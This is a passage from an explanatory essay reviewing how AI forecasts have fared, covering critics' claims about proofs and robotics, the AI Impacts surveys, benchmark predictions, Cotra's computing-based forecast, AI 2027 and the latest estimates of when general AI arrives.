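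Respondents could also choose their topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. Of those who did, 62% estimated that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people do. It isn't clear what half would mean. A language model that spends an hour thinking and a second running a program might be almost entirely neural by running time but still depend on the symbolic program for its answer.

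AAAI published the survey results in March 2025, before most of the progress described here. They are good evidence that the academic field doubted the leading approach at the time, but the survey didn't record the doubters' reasons, which may have been sound. The critics' claims about what language models could not do are more useful to examine.

### Long proofs

LeCun has often argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. By his reasoning, if each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

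The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a mistake can never be fixed. Models trained with reinforcement learning routinely notice errors and go back to fix them, because the training rewards whatever leads to a correct final answer.

Mathematics is the clearest test, because one false step can ruin a proof. In July 2024 a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It worked in a formal language so that a symbolic program could check each step, and it needed up to three days for some problems. This was a good result for the neurosymbolic camp. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary English. Kahn reports that AI systems had begun to tackle unproved conjectures by January 2026. By November, Pachocki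 was describing groundbreaking results.

Formal checkers are still very useful for verifying proofs, but the claim that language models can't sustain a long chain of exact reasoning has turned out to be wrong. Hassabis sets a harder standard, that a machine should come up with important conjectures of its own. Solving a problem posed by people doesn't meet it, however famous the problem is.

### Dishes and laundry

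LeCun's claim about the physical world looked much safer, given how few records there are of how people move.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at three-dimensional design. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth attempt it had made a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The robotics company XDOF then tested it on a real two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times, and it succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time, as 量子位 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*. The successor could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, neither of which any AI had done on this test before. All 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

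Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave language models a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two hands and a camera. Each model got five practice rounds at each of ten tasks, then ten scored rounds in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that in the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored rounds and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra had perfect scores at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part on a conveyor. Every model could walk to a goal without knocking anything over. But together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 rounds, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

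These results refute the claim that a system trained mainly on text can't control a body. Part of LeCun's position is still defensible, because the failures came in tasks that require handling soft or awkward objects in a tight space, where predicting the physical consequences of each movement would help most. The T-shirt result suggests that this limit isn't fixed either.

Language models are also beating systems designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated design, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Ten months after LeCun gave the lack of domestic robots as a reason to abandon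 language models, those models had become the best available way to control a robot. Most tasks on real robots, including doing the laundry, are still unsolved, and the robots are slow and expensive to run.

### Fifty hours behind the wheel

The objection that has survived best is that machines need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. Transformer's reporter qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

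The comparison somewhat overstates the teenager's advantage. A sixteen-year-old has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and Waymo's total includes miles it drove to carry passengers as well as to learn. Waymo also has to meet a much higher standard of safety than a new driver. But the gap is still enormous after generous allowances for these differences, and no language model has closed it by learning to drive a car on public roads in 50 hours.

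People also keep what they learn. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it loses whatever it learns during a task unless something stores it. Artificial Analysis let the models keep notes and code from their five practice rounds, and each scored round started from those files with the weights unchanged. A person who couldn't form new memories could still do some jobs with a good notebook, but notes are a poor way to learn a skill such as catching a ball, because nobody can fully describe it in writing.

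Each camp proposes a way to close this gap. LeCun expects a machine that already understands the physical world to need only a little practice, as V-JEPA 2 did with its 62 hours. Silver wants the machine to keep learning from everything it does. Cao would store new concepts in a graph, where the machine can change them immediately. The laboratories that build language models hope that larger memories, better notes and some form of continued training will be enough, and they have by far the most money to test this. No camp has yet shown a machine that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager.

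## How forecasts made since 2016 have fared

The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala analysed came from whoever had happened to publish one. Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts more systematically by putting the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, asking for probabilities as well as dates, and recording the answers before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts that have come due so far nearly all concern near-term matters, such as company revenue and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most forecasts of general AI can't be checked yet, and someone who was right about last year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about when general AI will arrive.

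### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those of 2016.

Their main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. A separate question, with the same two instructions, was about occupations instead of tasks.

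| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, although AlphaFold and GPT-3 both appeared in that time. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but researchers from the added ones gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

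The researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers already expected these tasks sooner than general AI, so smaller shifts are unsurprising. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then. Researchers in 2016 were evidently optimistic about many specific tasks, even though they expected general AI later than researchers did in 2023.

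In 2022, researchers thought AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. That forecast was too cautious, since AI could write them by 2024 at the latest, and arguably in 2023.

In all three surveys, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who earned it in North America. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so something besides technical knowledge influenced their answers.

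AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. One of the survey's forecasts, about famous unsolved problems in mathematics, has already proved badly wrong.

### Why the wording moves the date by decades

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The year 2047 is when the averaged curve reached 50%, not the middle researcher's answer.

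This method can be sensitive to small differences in the answers. Suppose half of a group is certain that general AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2100. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there for seventy years, so one or two people with slightly different views could move the group's date by decades. Real answers are more spread out than this, but Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

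The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The others gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. The published figure combines the two. People may treat the numbers in a question as a hint about the sensible range, so seeing "50 years" may make a long wait seem more plausible.

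The 17-year difference between the two forms of the question is larger than the shift from 2022 to 2023, but it can't have caused that shift, since both surveys used both forms. Even the longer answer in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is far larger, at 69 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues say the date for occupations is later because automating all labour requires "economic deployment" as well as ability. But the instructions for both questions included "Think feasibility, not adoption." 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents were picturing a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that would stay human. The instructions excluded such jobs too, though some respondents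 may have ignored them.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a late date for "all", while someone who reads "every task" without that preparation may picture typical tasks. Grace and colleagues mention the order as a possible cause but say they don't know what accounts for the gap. If the order is the cause, the later date may be the more carefully considered one, because automating all occupations depends on automating the last one.

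### Benchmark scores in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 people did. They expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

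| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
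| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents did well on FrontierMath, but their accuracy owed a lot to people who answered after a major new result. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an early review on LessWrong, notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement, with a year still to go.

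The survey's respondents badly underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did. So their errors didn't all go in the same direction, even though most of them thought AI was about to transform the world.

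Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected general AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, with the second slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be chance. One year of benchmark scores therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's date for general AI. People who agree about the scores can also disagree about their significance. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects general AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize and expects a longer wait, differ mainly over how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

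### Who did best and worst

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies did best and were only a little too optimistic. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at forecasting politics and world events, underestimated it most. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

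Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to track the opinions of experts, superforecasters and the public. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

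He gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow about halfway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He had also misjudged how scores rise on hard benchmarks, where counting percentage points leads people to underestimate later gains. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a later improvement of the same size may take a model from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

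"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight exaggeration. The AI Digest's respondents forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

An older set of forecasts gives a similar ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI and other possible dangers. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups did poorly on four questions about AI performance that the institute scored, though the experts did better. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that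 occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly. This works for elections and wars, but badly when a quantity multiplies each year. The record is good evidence that superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI from 2022 to 2026, but much weaker evidence that they are bad at forecasting AI in general, because the same assumption would have worked well if progress had slowed.

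### A mathematics problem, 28 years early

In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

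Other forecasters came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, gives a median expert estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Counting substantial help made the condition easier to meet. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict progress of this kind. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

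The researchers' forecasts were inconsistent even before the result came in. In 2023 they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047. Solving famous mathematics problems is one of those tasks, yet their forecast for it was 2054. Many respondents had probably not considered how their answers about one task and about all tasks were related, which is a reason to treat the 2047 forecast with caution whether it proves early or late.

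### Radiologists, superintelligence and code

Famous people have also made many forecasts that were too optimistic. In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that "within five years, deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he said it might take ten.

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, programs can match specialists at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and discuss them with other doctors. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only about reading images. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast, because a student who followed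 it in 2016 would have given up a career that is still in demand, and a country that followed it would now be short of radiologists.

Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in "less than five years". In 2024 he wrote that it would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", "may happen this year" and, if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. The best models still struggle with everyday physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

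In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on LessWrong, judges the six-month forecast "false in the relevant sense" and adds that lines of code are the wrong thing to count. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't said in March whose code he meant, but the forecast was plainly wrong for the world's programmers as a whole.

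The same review found that most of the predictions about 2025 that it checked overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but the best model scored 37.2%. Gary Marcus, however, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks listed in a bet he had made.

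AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has a similar tally. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed: those by Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and one by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, which predicted the Olympiad gold medal, was correct.

These lists seem to contradict Todd, but they draw on different forecasts. Both lists have a selection effect, as *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges, and the website deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". Todd relied mostly on surveys and panels, where people answer the questions they are given. It is quite possible that the typical panellist underestimated the pace of progress while the typical headline prediction overestimated it.

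As in 2012, forecasts of general AI itself can be shown wrong only if they were too early. But models have reached many benchmark targets, so the record of benchmark forecasts includes some that were too early and some that were too late.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tested for overconfidence by asking visitors to his website to forecast AI's near future. When he scored the early results, he found that people had been too sure of themselves, with outcomes falling above and below their ranges more often than they should have. Carlini advises having "very wide error bars" about the future of language models.

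Todd counted five of his formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and he greatly underestimated the other two. Five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, but one of the best-known forecasts of general AI had the same fault.

### Cotra's forecast from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a long report that forecast transformative AI from trends in computing. Hans Moravec had tried something similar, but he compared the brain with the speed of a computer. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system, and when somebody could afford it. The steps were roughly these:

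1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train general AI. One estimate was based on the human brain. Another was the total for every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations.
2. Take a weighted average of the estimates, because nobody knew which was right.
3. Forecast how quickly "effective computation" would grow. This is the number of operations a developer can afford, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
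4. Find the year in which the growing supply meets the requirement.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations. Cotra's dates centred on the 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that most of Cotra's report has held up. She was right that AI would improve mainly through more effective computation, and close to right about spending and the price of chips. But she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold according to Epoch AI's data. Most of the error came from her forecast that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 3.

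A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10^12, roughly the distance the review describes. The number of years needed is

log(10^12) / log(annual growth).

At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, this takes 21.6 years, from 2020 to about 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, to about 2032. Cotra's model gave later dates because it was more complicated and let growth slow down, but faster growth brings its forecast forward too. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

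Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper. It found that researchers in 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because she thought a narrow, well-defined problem would be easier to improve on than general AI. Later research found instead that efficiency improves fastest on hard problems, where easy gains remain. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on this part of the model.

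The measured figure is less certain than the review suggests. Experiments by Patel and Han imply that algorithms and data together increase efficiency by slightly less than a factor of two each year. With efficiency doubling each year and the assumed growth in computation unchanged, the simple calculation gives 2034 instead of 2032, still far from the 2050s.

According to the review, Cotra's headline date is twenty years too late. But general AI hasn't arrived, so that judgment is based on a comparison with newer forecasts. Only her assumptions about growth have been tested. If general AI turns out to need far more computation than she thought, or something other than computation, her forecast of the 2050s could still be right.

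Cotra's range of dates deserves more criticism than the date she forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the report gave general AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that the model treated important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had entered a range for a quantity she admitted knowing little about, the early dates would have looked much more likely.

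### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Many readers thought its timeline was absurdly fast. By Todd's account, events have since moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Revenue has grown faster than it did in the scenario, where the largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

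The scenario described the course of events the group thought single most likely, but their median dates were later. Those medians have since moved a great deal. In 2025, Lifland's median settings for the group's model gave March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

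A report by METR, a group that tests AI models, changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is about five months ahead of their scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

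They concluded that the model was wrong. They may be right, but a result that seemed so unlikely is also a reason to check the measurement. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company. Lifland and his colleagues made several simpler extrapolations from trends such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These rely partly on staff reports of their own productivity. A forecast that can move by five years in about a year is better read as a summary of the latest evidence than as a date to plan around.

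### Where the dates stand

The best recent survey on when general AI will arrive, from the spring of 2026, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In it, LEAP's members forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To meet the survey's demanding definition, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

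The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote such dates without the condition. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

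A new Anthropic model nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. The forecast was for METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for the new model.

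| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050, if this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
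| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In 2020, the typical date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was about fifty years away. 80,000 Hours reports that the date moved two years further into the future between February 2025 and February 2026. Metaculus's definition of general AI includes physical skills that most other definitions leave out, but it doesn't include the ability to work on long projects.

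In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, says he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. His argument depends on AI research being like mathematics. Both involve hard reasoning, but a program can check a proof in seconds, while an experiment on a large model can take weeks and a great deal of computing power.

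Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation was 2040. His and Patel's dates are about ten years apart, though both have seen the same proofs and benchmark scores. Part of the gap exists because they are forecasting different events. AI could match the best experts years before anyone built the machines to automate physical work.
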